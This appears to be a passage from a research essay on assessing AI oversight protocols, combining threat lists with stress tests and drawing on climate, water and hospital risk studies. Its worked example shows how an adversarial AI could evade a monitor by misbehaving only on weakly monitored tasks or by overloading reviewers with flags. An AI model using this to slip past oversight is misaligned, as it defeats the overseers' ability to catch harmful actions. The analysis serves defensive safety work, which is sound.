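Climate researchers have worked on combining the two approaches. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for finding scenarios that reveal a plan's weaknesses and also differ from one another, and applies it to infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins. *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017) introduces a collection of 13 articles, identifies the 2016 paper as the only one that combines the two aims, and calls for more combinations. Lempert is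 an author of both papers, so this isn't an independent endorsement. A set of scenarios can lack diversity because they are all similar, or because they are extreme in one respect and cautious in all the others. A set of threat models would have the second problem if they were all highly sophisticated and all assumed a normal workload.

More scenarios don't always help, though. Carlsen and Talebian, who assessed the diversity of published scenario sets, suggest there may be a trade-off between covering more possible futures and adding redundant scenarios.

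Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, tested a similar selection method on a standard imaginary problem, in which a town profits from activities that release phosphorus into a lake, but too much phosphorus does irreversible damage. They simulated 500 futures under each of five randomly generated policies, which made 2,500 cases. They kept the 206 that were in the worse half on all four of their measures, which included pollution and economic benefit. They then checked all of the more than 72 million possible sets of four cases to find the most diverse. They scored each set by averaging the distance between its two most similar cases with the mean distance between all its pairs.

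They had three reasons for not selecting on vulnerability alone. Scenario discovery gives a range of conditions, and picking particular points from it is rather subjective. Severe cases also leave out much of the variety a plan has to handle. Finally, different plans fail under different conditions, so cases chosen to expose one plan's weaknesses may be a poor test of another. This last reason matters when comparing oversight protocols, because a protocol with few reviewers and a good monitor will fail under different conditions from one with many reviewers and a poor monitor.

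The policies Eker and Kwakkel designed for the four selected cases offered a wider range of trade-offs than policies designed for a single reference case, and mostly held up better. But policies designed for four cases drawn at random from the 2,500 did about as well. The benefit seems to have come from using several cases, with careful selection adding little. Careful selection might add more in a problem with rarer failures, but a developer choosing cases this way should probably include a few random ones as a check.

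### A monitor and its reviewers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A monitor screens N actions a day by an AI system. It flags a share f of the harmless ones by mistake, and it flags a harmful one with probability d. Reviewers can check C flags a day, and they judge a harmful action correctly with probability r. The share of harmful actions that the protocol catches is

share caught = d × r × min(1, C/(fN))

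The last term is the share of flags that reviewers read. It is 1 until there are more flags than they can check, and then it falls. The formula assumes that harmful actions are too rare to add noticeably to the number of flags, that reviewers take flags in random order, and that an unread flag has no effect.

On a normal day N is 100,000 and f is 1%, so the monitor raises 1,000 false alarms. The reviewers can check 1,200, so they read them all. With d and r both at 0.95, the protocol catches 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, of harmful actions. The company has set its threshold at 80%. The protocol reaches that level when the number of flags per day is

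0.95 × 0.95 × 1,200 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1,354

and it fails when there are more. The assessors then run a stress test with five values of N and five of f. The table gives the share of harmful actions caught in each case.

| Actions per day | f = 0.5% | f = 0.75% | f = 1% | f = 1.25% | f = 1.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 87% | 72% |
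| 120,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72% | 60% |
| 140,000 | 90% | 90% | 77% | 62% | 52% |
| 160,000 | 90% | 90% | 68% | 54% | 45% |

The protocol fails in 9 of the 25 cases. A simple description of these failures is the box "N is at least 120,000 and f is at least 1%", which contains nine cases, eight of them failures. Its coverage (the share of all failures that it captures) and its density (the share of cases inside it that fail) are therefore both 8/9. The passing case in the box has 120,000 actions and a 1% false alarm rate, which gives the reviewers exactly as many flags as they can check.

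The failure outside the box, with 100,000 actions and a false alarm rate of 1.5%, is arguably the most important of the nine because it can happen at today's workload. An assessor who examined only the three worst cases, at 45%, 52% and 54%, would miss it too. Those three are neighbours in the table and all involve a much heavier workload, so this is a small example of why it helps to examine diverse cases.

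In this case, the number of flags per day, f × N, works better than a box. It separates all nine failures from all 16 passes and is easy to count.

### What each assessment misses

Suppose a red team has written a list of threats to the same protocol, and every strategy on it makes harmful actions look harmless, which lowers d in the formula. The team tests them on a normal day, and the best one lowers d to 0.87. The protocol still catches 0.87 × 0.95, or 83%, so it passes. The red team has done its job properly but found none of the nine failures, because nothing on its list changes N or f.

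Combining the two results reveals a tenth failure. With d at 0.87, the protocol can handle only about 1,240 flags a day. The case with 100,000 actions and a false alarm rate of 1.25% produces 1,250 flags, and the share caught drops from 87% to 79%. Neither test found this failure because the red team tested on normal days and the stress test used the normal value of d.

(The example is a little unfair to people who start from threats, since STRIDE would probably have led them to overloaded reviewers. They would still need the calculation to find out that the trouble starts at 1,354 flags.)

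A more serious problem is that the stress test can miss tasks where d is unusually low. So far d has been the same for every task. Suppose instead that it is 0.60 for 5% of tasks, perhaps those in an unusual programming language, and 0.95 for the rest. The average d is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 0.93. If harmful actions are spread evenly across tasks, the protocol catches an average of 89% of them on a normal day. If the assessors rerun the stress test with the average d, the same nine cases fail and the other 16 still pass.

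But if an opponent misbehaves only on the weak tasks, the protocol catches 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%, of harmful actions even when the reviewers have read every flag, so all 25 cases fail.

If the assessors had also varied d in the stress test, they would have seen that the protocol fails when d is 0.60. They might have dismissed that result as far-fetched because the monitor's average is 0.93, but it looks plausible once they consider where an opponent would choose to act. The stress test therefore has to draw on the threat list, which shows here that d needs a separate value for each type of task.

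The remedies interact too. Reviewers can't simply check every action on the weak tasks, because there are 5,000 of those a day, more than four times what they can read. The company could make the monitor more sensitive on those tasks. Say this raises d there from 0.60 to 0.90, but also raises the false alarm rate there from 1% to 8%. The weak tasks now produce 400 flags a day instead of 50, which brings the total to 1,350. The reviewers can't keep up, so the share caught on the weak tasks is

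0.90 × 0.95 × 1,200 ÷ 1,350 = 76%

That is much better than 57%, but still a failure. The share caught on all the other tasks has dropped from 90% to 80%, barely above the threshold. A team working only from the threat list could easily calculate 0.90 × 0.95 = 86% and record the problem as fixed. To actually reach 86%, reviewers would have to be able to check another 150 flags a day.

### Which failures are within reach

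The protocol starts at 100,000 actions a day and a 1% false alarm rate, with d at 0.95 for most tasks. It fails if the AI system takes more than about 135,000 actions a day at the same false alarm rate, or if the false alarm rate rises above about 1.35% at the same workload.

If the workload grew at an ordinary 3% a month, it would pass the limit in the eleventh month, which gives the company time to hire. The false alarm rate could change suddenly, for instance after an update to the monitor or when the AI system starts a new kind of work. The false alarm rate therefore needs attention first, even though the worst numbers in the table come from both changes together.

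Next the assessors ask what the AI system could influence. If people decide how many actions it takes, an adversarial system has little influence over N. If the system decides how to divide up its work, it may have some control over N, which the company can remove by setting a fixed daily limit. A limit of 130,000 would keep the share caught at 83% or better, provided the false alarm rate stays at 1%. The system could already exploit the weak tasks, because it does some of them every day. The company should therefore deal with them before the other two problems, perhaps by withholding those tasks until the monitor improves.

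The assessors could put the three problems in order without estimating any probabilities. They needed to know only how fast the workload was growing, who controlled it, and which tasks the AI system was doing. A planner using decision scaling gets more information than that from climate projections.

### Steps that a reviewer could check

A safety case that follows the combined order should leave a record that an outsider can inspect. The steps might be:

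1. Set the performance threshold before running any tests, and record who chose it.
2. List the conditions to vary, with ranges that go well beyond what anyone expects. The reviewer checks that today's values are not near the edge.
3. Run the stress test and keep the full table, including failures outside any summary box. The reviewer recalculates a few cases.
4. Have people who haven't seen the results write the threat list.
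5. For every threat, write down which quantity in the model it would change. If there isn't one, add it and run the stress test again.
6. For every part of the failing region, record what could bring it about, how soon, and the evidence. Treat it as reachable if nobody knows.
7. After each remedy, repeat the stress test with the worst values from the threat list. Then choose something to watch, such as the number of flags per day, and a level at which work stops.

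The fifth step probably matters most. Without it, a developer can produce two respectable documents that have no effect on each other.

### The price of a second list

The main objection is that combining the two assessments takes more work and leaves the developer with two incomplete lists to maintain. The red team could have used the time spent on a stress test to find a better strategy. A threat that nobody thinks of will still be missing from both lists. Combining the assessments can also give people more risks to write down without giving them more time to fix them, and unfixed risks were already the problem with the Nimrod's safety case.

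Mengesha's paper is about company policies, but it gives reasons to take the effort involved seriously. Turning a general commitment into thresholds and triggers takes substantial work to map scenarios and find signposts. A trigger that goes off too easily loses credibility and creates pressure to relax the standard, while one that is too lax lets harm build up. Indicators also need constant upkeep, or they become occasional check-ins. NIST similarly notes that the expert time and tools needed for a quantitative assessment can outweigh the benefit of the extra rigour.

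In the example, the stress test costs almost nothing because it applies one formula 25 times. The expense comes from measuring d for each type of task. If the assessors try 100 harmful test actions on a type of task where the true value of d is 0.60, their estimate will typically be within about ten percentage points of it. Doing this for 20 equally common types of task takes 2,000 test actions, whereas 100 spread across all the tasks would give a decent estimate of the average. The assessors also have to repeat the work when the monitor changes.

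Mylius suggests ways to make systematic hazard analysis less work, and these would probably help here too. Analysts can start with the losses that matter most and add others later, and language models may be able to do more of the analysis when the method is systematic. Mylius also proposes using such an analysis to check the coverage of a developer's existing safety measures, so a company that already has a threat list wouldn't have to start over.

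The objection is strongest for a small developer whose reviewers are far below their limit. If they receive 300 flags a day and can handle 1,200, a short calculation shows that overload is a distant problem, and the red team should get nearly all the remaining money. A company already at 1,000 flags a day, with a growing workload, has much less reason to economise on the stress test.

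## What lists of threats miss

A second list is worth making only if the first leaves a lot out. In studies by psychologists, software engineers and hospital researchers, people listing what could go wrong often missed more than half of it.

### A diagram with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In an experiment published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failed starts belonged under each branch. Two more groups saw the same diagram with three of the named branches removed. In the instructions, the researchers warned all the students that the named categories probably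 didn't cover every possibility.

Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that people moved only a fraction of them, and that professional car mechanics made the same mistake.

| Who saw the shortened diagram | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
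| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The third column is the total that people who saw the full diagram (93 students or 13 mechanics) put under "other" and the removed branches. The second group of students saw a diagram without the battery branch, which those with the full diagram considered the most common cause.

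The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics allowed for about 41% of the missing causes, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same shortened diagram, although there were so few mechanics that the difference could be due to chance.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail in the first place. A short threat list might similarly make the protocol look safer to someone reviewing a safety case.

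*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested availability, ambiguity and credibility as explanations for the effect. Availability means that people don't think of causes the diagram leaves out. Ambiguity means that people count a missing cause under a branch that is still there. A student with no branch for the starting system, for example, might have counted a bad starter motor under "battery". That would make the result less worrying, because the student wouldn't have forgotten the cause. Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes. This trust would be especially likely to mislead a reviewer reading a threat list by well-known experts.

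Slovic and colleagues also describe what experts tend to overlook, such as safeguards that fail together. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because nobody had separated their control cables. Experts also forget that people respond to safety measures. Dams and levees make floods rarer but encourage building on flood plains, so the average yearly loss can go up. Similarly, reviewers might check less carefully because they trust a monitor.

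### Students with a checklist

The fault-tree experiment measured how well people notice gaps in someone else's list. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, counted the threats people missed when they wrote the list themselves.

In one study, 41 final-year master's students, in ten teams, applied STRIDE (a six-category method for listing attacks) to a newspaper publisher's digital system. The students had more training than most Microsoft practitioners reportedly got, and they worked from a published catalogue of possible threats. Two of the researchers decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then marked each team's report.

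The average team found 21 correct threats, added 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. On average, 81% of the threats a team listed were correct, but the team found only 36% of those that applied. The teams found about 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. The best team found 53 and missed 2, while the worst found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't reliably find more. In the third year of the study, 16 more students analysed a version of the system with some security controls already in place, and found 31% of the threats that applied.

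Scandariato and colleagues counted only threats from the catalogue, so the student teams were missing items on a checklist they had been told to use. The researchers saw no particular threat that everyone forgot, and suspect that the number of threats overwhelmed the teams. The catalogue had 20 entries for denial of service alone, and teams missed almost three of these threats for every one they found. An overload of alerts is a form of denial of service, so a team using STRIDE could easily miss it even with that category printed on the form.

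The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed.

Counting threats also gives a trivial threat the same weight as a disastrous one. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared two techniques used by industrial experts, who considered risk at the start in one and at the end in the other. The experts who considered risk first found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in more detail whether an attack was feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. Both groups found high-priority threats at about the same rate, so the first group may have found more of them partly because it worked longer.

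Experiments with language models have so far tested whether they can classify threats they are given, which is easier than finding threats that people have left out. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) gave five models a set of threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories each belonged to. The highest accuracy was 72%, but the models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the best available, so this result is weak evidence of what a current model could do. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) sets a similar task with six threats, and compares general models with ones adapted to a specialist field.

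### Two teams, one procedure

Hospital teams using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) list how each step of a process could fail, then score each failure for severity, probability and how easily someone would detect it.

In 2009, two teams from hospitals in the same English NHS trust separately applied failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. According to the summary in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists, and the teams didn't agree on the top five. One team made 26 recommendations and the other 39, with 9 in common, so the trust would have spent its money quite differently depending on which team it asked.

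Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, found that both teams had described the process accurately but had trouble imagining what could go wrong with it. Shebl and colleagues compared the teams' lists of possible failures with 22 incidents that staff had reported between January 2006 and January 2009. Thirteen were of a type that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and in two someone had prescribed the wrong route for giving the drug. A consultant who hadn't taken part also pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies.

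People using different methods disagree to a similar extent. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each had five participants, matched by profession, and the same facilitators. The first group spent two hours on a structured series of "what if" questions and identified 61 risks. The second spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and identified 72. Less than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other, and neither list overlapped much with the risks found earlier through staff interviews and incident investigations.

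The difference between the risks the two methods found may come mostly from the people who applied them, since the antibiotic teams used the same method and disagreed about as much.

The same doubt applies to comparisons of older techniques with STPA, Leveson's method of working back from losses. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas write that STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, often involving software. That may well be true, since analysts using STPA look at interactions that FMEA's step-by-step search tends to skip. But a convincing test would need several teams using each method, and would preferably be run by someone who hadn't developed either.

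### Estimating what nobody listed

Scandariato and colleagues could count the overlooked threats because they had a catalogue to compare against. Nobody has one for an oversight protocol, but we can still estimate how much a list leaves out.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for two teams that write their lists independently:

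estimated total = (items on list A × items on list B) ÷ items on both lists

For the antibiotic teams, this gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 possible failures. Together the teams listed 50 + 50 − 17 = 83 different failures, which is 56% of the estimated total. Each team alone listed about 34%.

The incident reports provide a rough check. The teams had listed the types of failure behind 13 of the 22 incidents, or 59%, which is very close to 56%. Some of that closeness is luck, since with only 22 incidents the true share could easily be anywhere from 40% to nearly 80%. The incident figure also gives more weight to failures that happen often.

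The formula assumes that all failures are equally easy to find and that the teams don't tend to miss the same ones. In practice some failures are obvious, so both teams list them, and the large overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are. This problem would probably be severe for two red teams from the same AI company. The result also depends on what counts as the same item. When two of the researchers on the warfarin study independently matched its lists, their agreement was only moderate at first (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

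A second team also takes time. Westgard quotes an estimate that a typical healthcare FMEA takes eight people eight meetings of an hour and a half each, or 96 hours of staff time. Hospitals struggle to find that much time. During a six-month trial reported in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in children's and adolescents' care proposed 19 analyses, completed 8, and dropped 7 for lack of time. Another 96 hours is not much for a company that trains frontier AI models.

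Incident records are useful because they don't depend on what the assessors imagined, but they include only failures that somebody noticed. Staff can often see from a chart that a patient missed a dose, but if an AI system gets a harmful action past a monitor and its reviewers, there may be no report. A list of threats that covers every recorded incident could therefore omit the failures that the protocol is worst at detecting.

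A developer could also plant known weaknesses in a copy of the protocol and see how many the assessors find. Suppose they find 12 of 20 planted weaknesses, along with 30 genuine ones. If the planted weaknesses are typical, the assessors find about 60% of the weaknesses, so the protocol has about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 genuine ones. But the planted weaknesses may not be typical, because whoever plants them has to think of them first. Planting is therefore better for catching careless assessors than for revealing a kind of weakness that nobody has thought of.

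### In defence of an incomplete list

People who start from threats can reply that a list may omit most threats and still lead to the right safeguards, because one safeguard often stops many attacks. Scandariato and colleagues have some evidence for this from the third year of their study, when students wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four teams assumed that users would log in and gave no further detail. Afterwards, they asked for credentials that are hard to guess, sessions that expire, and monitoring of login attempts. The same teams had found only 31% of the threats. The sample is tiny, and the researchers present the comparison as preliminary.

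The omitted threats may also matter less than the ones on the list. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a systematic review, describes a study in which hospital staff identified 102 risks. Those involved judged that the top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk, but that total included only the risks they had identified. If the antibiotic teams had done the same calculation, their total would have excluded the risk from omitted doses. The findings of Tuma and colleagues better support the idea that omitted threats matter less, because they suggest that analysts who consider risk early find more of the serious threats.

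Lists also improve when the people writing them look beyond their own experience, as Shebl and colleagues recommend. Most of the incidents in their study had happened before the two teams met, so the teams would have listed omitted doses if they had spent an afternoon checking the trust's own database. AI developers can likewise use their own incidents, and a red team can add strategies not yet reported.

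These are good reasons to keep threat lists and put more work into them. They give less support to a safety case that depends on having listed every strategy. Better categories would help there too, but a reviewer would still need some estimate of what was missing.

### From hospitals to AI oversight

None of these studies involved an oversight protocol, so their exact percentages shouldn't be applied to one. The STRIDE figure comes from student teams that each spent about 25 hours on the analysis. The participants in the warfarin workshops had never used such methods before. A professional red team that works on one protocol for months ought to do better.

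The students, however, had a catalogue of threats to work from. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) argues that traditional threat modelling is aimed at flaws in deterministic software and doesn't translate directly to the ways machine-learning systems fail. Tampering, for example, has to include contaminating a model's training data, and an attacker may gain extra privileges by persuading a model to ignore its restrictions. Analysts of oversight protocols have to work out many of the entries for themselves, which is surely harder than looking them up.

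The basic human difficulty probably does carry over. Mechanics know cars and hospital pharmacists know antibiotics, and both still missed ordinary things.

Lists of breaking conditions also miss things. Nobody was attacking the car or the antibiotic patients, so the fault tree and the FMEA lists are closer to what a vulnerability-first assessor would write than to a list of adversary strategies. A student team using STRIDE found 36% of the threats in the catalogue, and by the overlap estimate, a single hospital team found about 34% of the possible failures. The two figures come from very different measurements and are probably close by coincidence, but they don't suggest that failures are easier to list than threats.

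## What stress tests miss

Before running a stress test, analysts have to decide which conditions to vary, how far each one can go, and whether they move together. A computer then tries thousands of combinations that nobody would have thought to put on a threat list. Research on the Colorado River suggests that the analysts' decisions can change the result.

### What "scenario-neutral" means

Planners often call stress tests scenario-neutral. *Scenario-neutral approach to climate change impact studies* (Prudhomme, Wilby and colleagues, 2010) proposed such a test to check the extra margin that engineers allow for climate change, using river flooding as the example. As with decision scaling, analysts can keep the results when new climate scenarios appear.

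In *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, Reed explains that "neutral" means treating every future in the test as equally likely until planners judge the likelihoods after the test.

But this equal treatment applies only to the futures that analysts choose to test. Analysts who let rainfall drop by up to 30% will test more dry futures than analysts who stop at 10%, so they will probably find that the same reservoir fails more often. In the earlier example of a monitor and its reviewers, the protocol passed in 16 of 25 cases, or 64%. If the assessors had stopped at 120,000 actions a day and a false alarm rate of 1.25%, the same protocol would have passed in 11 of 12 cases, or 92%.

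### One river, four designs

*Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (Quinn et al., 2020) examined how much such choices matter in the Upper Colorado River Basin. Hundreds of users there hold rights to the river's water under prior appropriation, which fills the oldest rights first. A drought can therefore leave one farm with all its water and a neighbouring farm with very little.

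They tested the users' vulnerability to changes in the river's flow with four experimental designs:

- evenly spread samples centred on recent history
- scenarios informed by climate projections
- scenarios informed by reconstructions of the distant past
- evenly spread samples wide enough to span the other three

For each design, they ran a variance-based sensitivity analysis, which divides the variation in a result among the factors that cause it. Planners use such analyses to decide what to monitor. For example, if most of the variation in a town's water shortages comes from the timing of snowmelt, the town should monitor snowmelt.

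Which factors mattered and which users were most robust depended on which of the four designs was used. Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, reports that the distribution of shortages among users and the choice of factors to monitor could vary starkly. Quinn and colleagues ranked users here, not policies, but the rankings affect policy because a plan to protect the most vulnerable users would protect different people depending on the design.

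Some simple arithmetic shows how a range can affect a factor's importance. Suppose a shortage is just demand minus river flow, and the analysts vary the two independently and evenly. The variance of an evenly spread factor is w²/12, where w is the width of its range, so

flow's share of the variation = w²(flow) ÷ [w²(flow) + w²(demand)]

With equal ranges, flow accounts for half of the variation. If the analysts double the range for flow, its share rises to 80%. They would then probably spend the monitoring budget on stream gauges, even though nothing about the river has changed.

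### Scores change more than rankings

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, measured how the choice of futures affects the measured robustness of plans. They used the imaginary polluted lake that Eker and Kwakkel also studied, with 4,611 plans for limiting the town's pollution and 18,000 futures grouped into 300 sets. Some sets covered the possible futures evenly, some clustered around four very different futures, and some ranged from the best conditions to the worst. For each plan and set, they calculated 11 measures of robustness, including the worst result, the average result, and the share of futures in which the plan performs acceptably.

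Switching from one kind of set of futures to another usually changed the robustness scores by more than 10%. Varying the number of futures in a set between 20 and 100 usually made much less difference than changing where those futures lay. Scores based on pollution were more sensitive than those based on the town's economic benefit, because the lake has a tipping point and futures clustered on one side of it reveal little about the other.

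The order of the plans changed much less. McPhail and colleagues checked this with Kendall's tau, which compares the plans in pairs and runs from +1, if every pair has the same order under two sets of futures, to −1, if every pair is reversed. Agreement was mostly moderate to high. One exception was ranking plans by how reliably they kept the lake clean in their best future. Nearly every plan was 100% reliable in at least one future, so most plans tied, and a tiny change in one score could change the order.

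This is fairly good news for a developer choosing between two oversight protocols, since the better one may well score higher whichever futures the developer tests. It is less helpful for a safety case, which has to show that one protocol meets a fixed threshold. If picking different futures can move a score by more than 10%, a protocol that passes by a small margin might have failed with another set.

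The experiment also couldn't show whether the rankings would stay stable if analysts added a factor or widened a range, because all the sets varied the same five factors within the same ranges. McPhail and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau in which widening a range reversed the ranking. A fixed plan for an airport did better than an adaptive one when the futures covered a narrow range of demand, but the adaptive plan did better when the range was wider.

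### A factor that nobody varied

All four of Quinn's designs concerned the river's flow. A companion study also varied what people do with the water. *Supporting Information for "Defining robustness, vulnerabilities, and consequential scenarios"*, by Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues, lists 14 factors, including irrigation demand, reservoir storage and the demand for transbasin diversions, which carry water out of the basin. For three users, they tested how well each factor alone predicted whether the user would succeed or fail. They scored the predictions with McFadden's pseudo-R², on which 0 means the factor doesn't help and higher is better.

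| User | What counts as success | Best single predictor | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holder of a mid-ranking right | 10% shortages at most 80% of the time | Timing of snowmelt | 0.20 |
| Same user | 80% shortages at most 20% of the time | Average flow in dry years | 0.20 |
| Holder of a junior right | 10% shortages at most 80% of the time | Average flow in wet years | 0.16 |
| Same user | 40% shortages at most 10% of the time | Average flow in dry years | 0.31 |
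| Transbasin diversion | 70% shortages at most 30% of the time | Transbasin demand | 0.52 |
| Same user | 80% shortages at most 20% of the time | Transbasin demand | 0.33 |

For the transbasin diversion in the fifth row, the second-highest factor scores only 0.03. Analysts who varied only the river's flow would have missed the main reason this user runs short, though thousands of runs might have made their results look thorough. If they had studied only the other two users, they could reasonably have dropped transbasin demand from the test, because it scores 0.00 for both.

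The table also shows that the test's result depends on the performance threshold. The holder of the mid-ranking right should watch the snowmelt if concerned about small shortages, and the dry years if concerned about large ones. Similarly, a company that changed its threshold for an oversight protocol might have to monitor something else.

### A range that stops too soon

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the big dams on the Colorado, uses flow records that it calls the "Stress Test". The bureau used to base its five-year projections on the whole record since 1906. According to its description, quoted on the water blog Inkstain (2021), it now replays only the flows from 1988 to 2019, which are 10% lower on average. (The bureau uses the results to estimate probabilities, so this isn't a stress test in the sense of one that ignores likelihood.)

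Udall and Fleck (2021), in *Is the Colorado River "Stress Test" stressful enough?*, call the stress test an important step but argue that it doesn't go far enough. Salehabadi, Tarboton and colleagues (2020), in *The Future Hydrology of the Colorado River Basin*, reach a similar conclusion after comparing the recent record with older droughts.

| Period | Average flow, million acre-feet a year |
| --- | --- |
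| 1906–2018, the long record | 14.8 |
| 1988–2019, the official Stress Test | 13.3 |
| 1953–1977 | 12.9 |
| 2000–2018 | 12.4 |
| 1576–1600, estimated from tree rings | 11.8 |
| 2000–2004 | 9.4 |

The official window includes the very dry years from 2000 to 2004 but gives them little weight. If the bureau replays the 32 years once from each starting year, only one of the 32 five-year runs consists entirely of that drought. Yet the two main reservoirs, Powell and Mead, lost about 25 million acre-feet during it. Udall and Fleck think a prudent planner would test the system directly against those five years as a reasonable worst case.

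The drought of the late 1500s is a different problem because it was longer and drier than the drought of 2000–2018, so no replay of recent decades can reproduce it. Salehabadi and colleagues built 100 artificial sequences from each of three past droughts, including this one, and found long periods in which Lake Powell would be too low to generate hydropower. The most severe climate projections they considered were even worse.

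Even 600 years of records may not be enough to set a safe limit, because the climate that produced them is changing. Colorado Newsline's *The government takes a dim view of the Colorado River's future* (2025) cites research that attributes between a third and a half of the reduction in the river's flow from 2000 to 2014 to greenhouse gas emissions. Assessors of an oversight protocol have a much shorter record, perhaps a year or two of logs from AI systems that the company has since replaced.

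### Factors that move together

In the Upper Colorado, farmers need more irrigation water when there is little rain, which is also when the river is low. Analysts who sample demand and flow independently will generate as many dry years with low demand as with high demand. Hadjimichael and colleagues avoided this by estimating the historical relationship between demand and flow and building it into their artificial years.

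Suppose demand and flow vary equally and have a correlation of −0.8 (a made-up figure). The variance of the shortage is then 1.8 times what it would be if they were independent, so the typical swing is about a third larger. A thorough test that sampled them independently would still include some years with low flow and high demand, but too few, and planners might dismiss them as bad luck.

Years can also depend on one another. In Hadjimichael's model of the river, the climate switches between a wet state and a dry state. A dry year has a 68% chance of leading to another dry year, and a wet year has a 65% chance of leading to another wet one, so about 52% of years are dry in the long run. The chance that any given five years are all dry is

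0.52 × 0.68⁴ ≈ 11%

If every year were independent, it would be 0.52⁵, or about 4%. Salehabadi and colleagues put their years in random order, and justify this by noting that flows in successive years are only weakly correlated. The correlation is weak in Hadjimichael's model as well, at about 0.13 going by its parameters, but five-year dry spells are still almost three times as likely. (Random order does less harm in Salehabadi's sequences, which draw on drought periods in the first place.)

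Drought can also hit several rivers at once. The basins on Colorado's West Slope supply about 70% of the water entering Lake Powell in a typical year, according to *Unraveling The Drivers Of Water Shortage Across Spatial Scales And Sectors*. *Exploring the Spatially Compounding Multi‐Sectoral Drought Vulnerabilities in Colorado's West Slope* introduces a method for generating flows in all these basins together. If analysts generated each river's flow separately, a wet year on one river would too often offset a dry year on another.

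In the monitor example, a new kind of work could raise both the number of actions and the false alarm rate. The assessors' table includes that combination but doesn't show how likely the two are to rise together.

### Why analysts can't vary everything

Analysts could avoid some of these omissions by varying every factor they can think of, but testing every combination of k factors with ten values each takes 10ᵏ runs.

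| Factors | Runs | Time at one second per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | Under 2 minutes |
| 5 | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| 14 | 100 trillion | About 3 million years |

Changing one factor at a time takes far fewer runs. Testing ten values for each of 14 factors takes only 140, but none of those runs combines two changes. *Are the results of the groundwater model robust?* (2019), a critique of a groundwater study, puts the share of possibilities this approach explores at 16% for five factors. That matches the share of a five-dimensional cube filled by the largest ball that fits inside it. If the starting point is at the centre, every test that changes only one factor lies within that ball, and the corners, where several factors are extreme at once, lie outside it. The share is 79% for two factors and only 0.25% for ten. Even these figures overstate the coverage, because the tests lie along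 a few lines and don't fill the ball.

Most analysts take a sample instead, often a Latin hypercube. Sampling works well for failures that occupy a large part of the space, and adding an irrelevant factor doesn't make the others harder to sample. Small failing regions are harder to find. If a plan fails only when three factors are all in their worst tenth, the failing region is a thousandth of the space, and a sample of 1,000 futures has about a 37% chance of missing it. With four such factors, the chance is about 90%.

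Analysts can do many more runs with a surrogate model, a quick statistical approximation fitted to a limited number of runs of the full model. *Global Sensitivity of Simulated Water Balance Indicators Under Future Climate Change* combines a surrogate with this kind of sampling to study 46 parameters of a hydrologic model of the Colorado Basin. Analysts still have to do the initial runs of the full model, and the surrogate may smooth over a sudden change that falls between them. This matters particularly in a stress test because a failing region often begins at a sudden change, such as the lake's tipping point or the moment when reviewers fall behind. It makes sense to run the full model again near the region's boundary.

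### What planners do about it

Much of the criticism of these methods comes from planners who use them. Quinn and colleagues, as Eos reports, recommend testing several competing hypotheses about the future, because nobody can know which is most plausible. Reed goes a little further, concluding that there is no strictly neutral way to explore complex problems and that analysts should explore different experimental designs just as they explore different futures. Planners have more reason to trust a finding if two designs identify the same vulnerability, and if the designs disagree, they at least know that the finding depends on an assumption.

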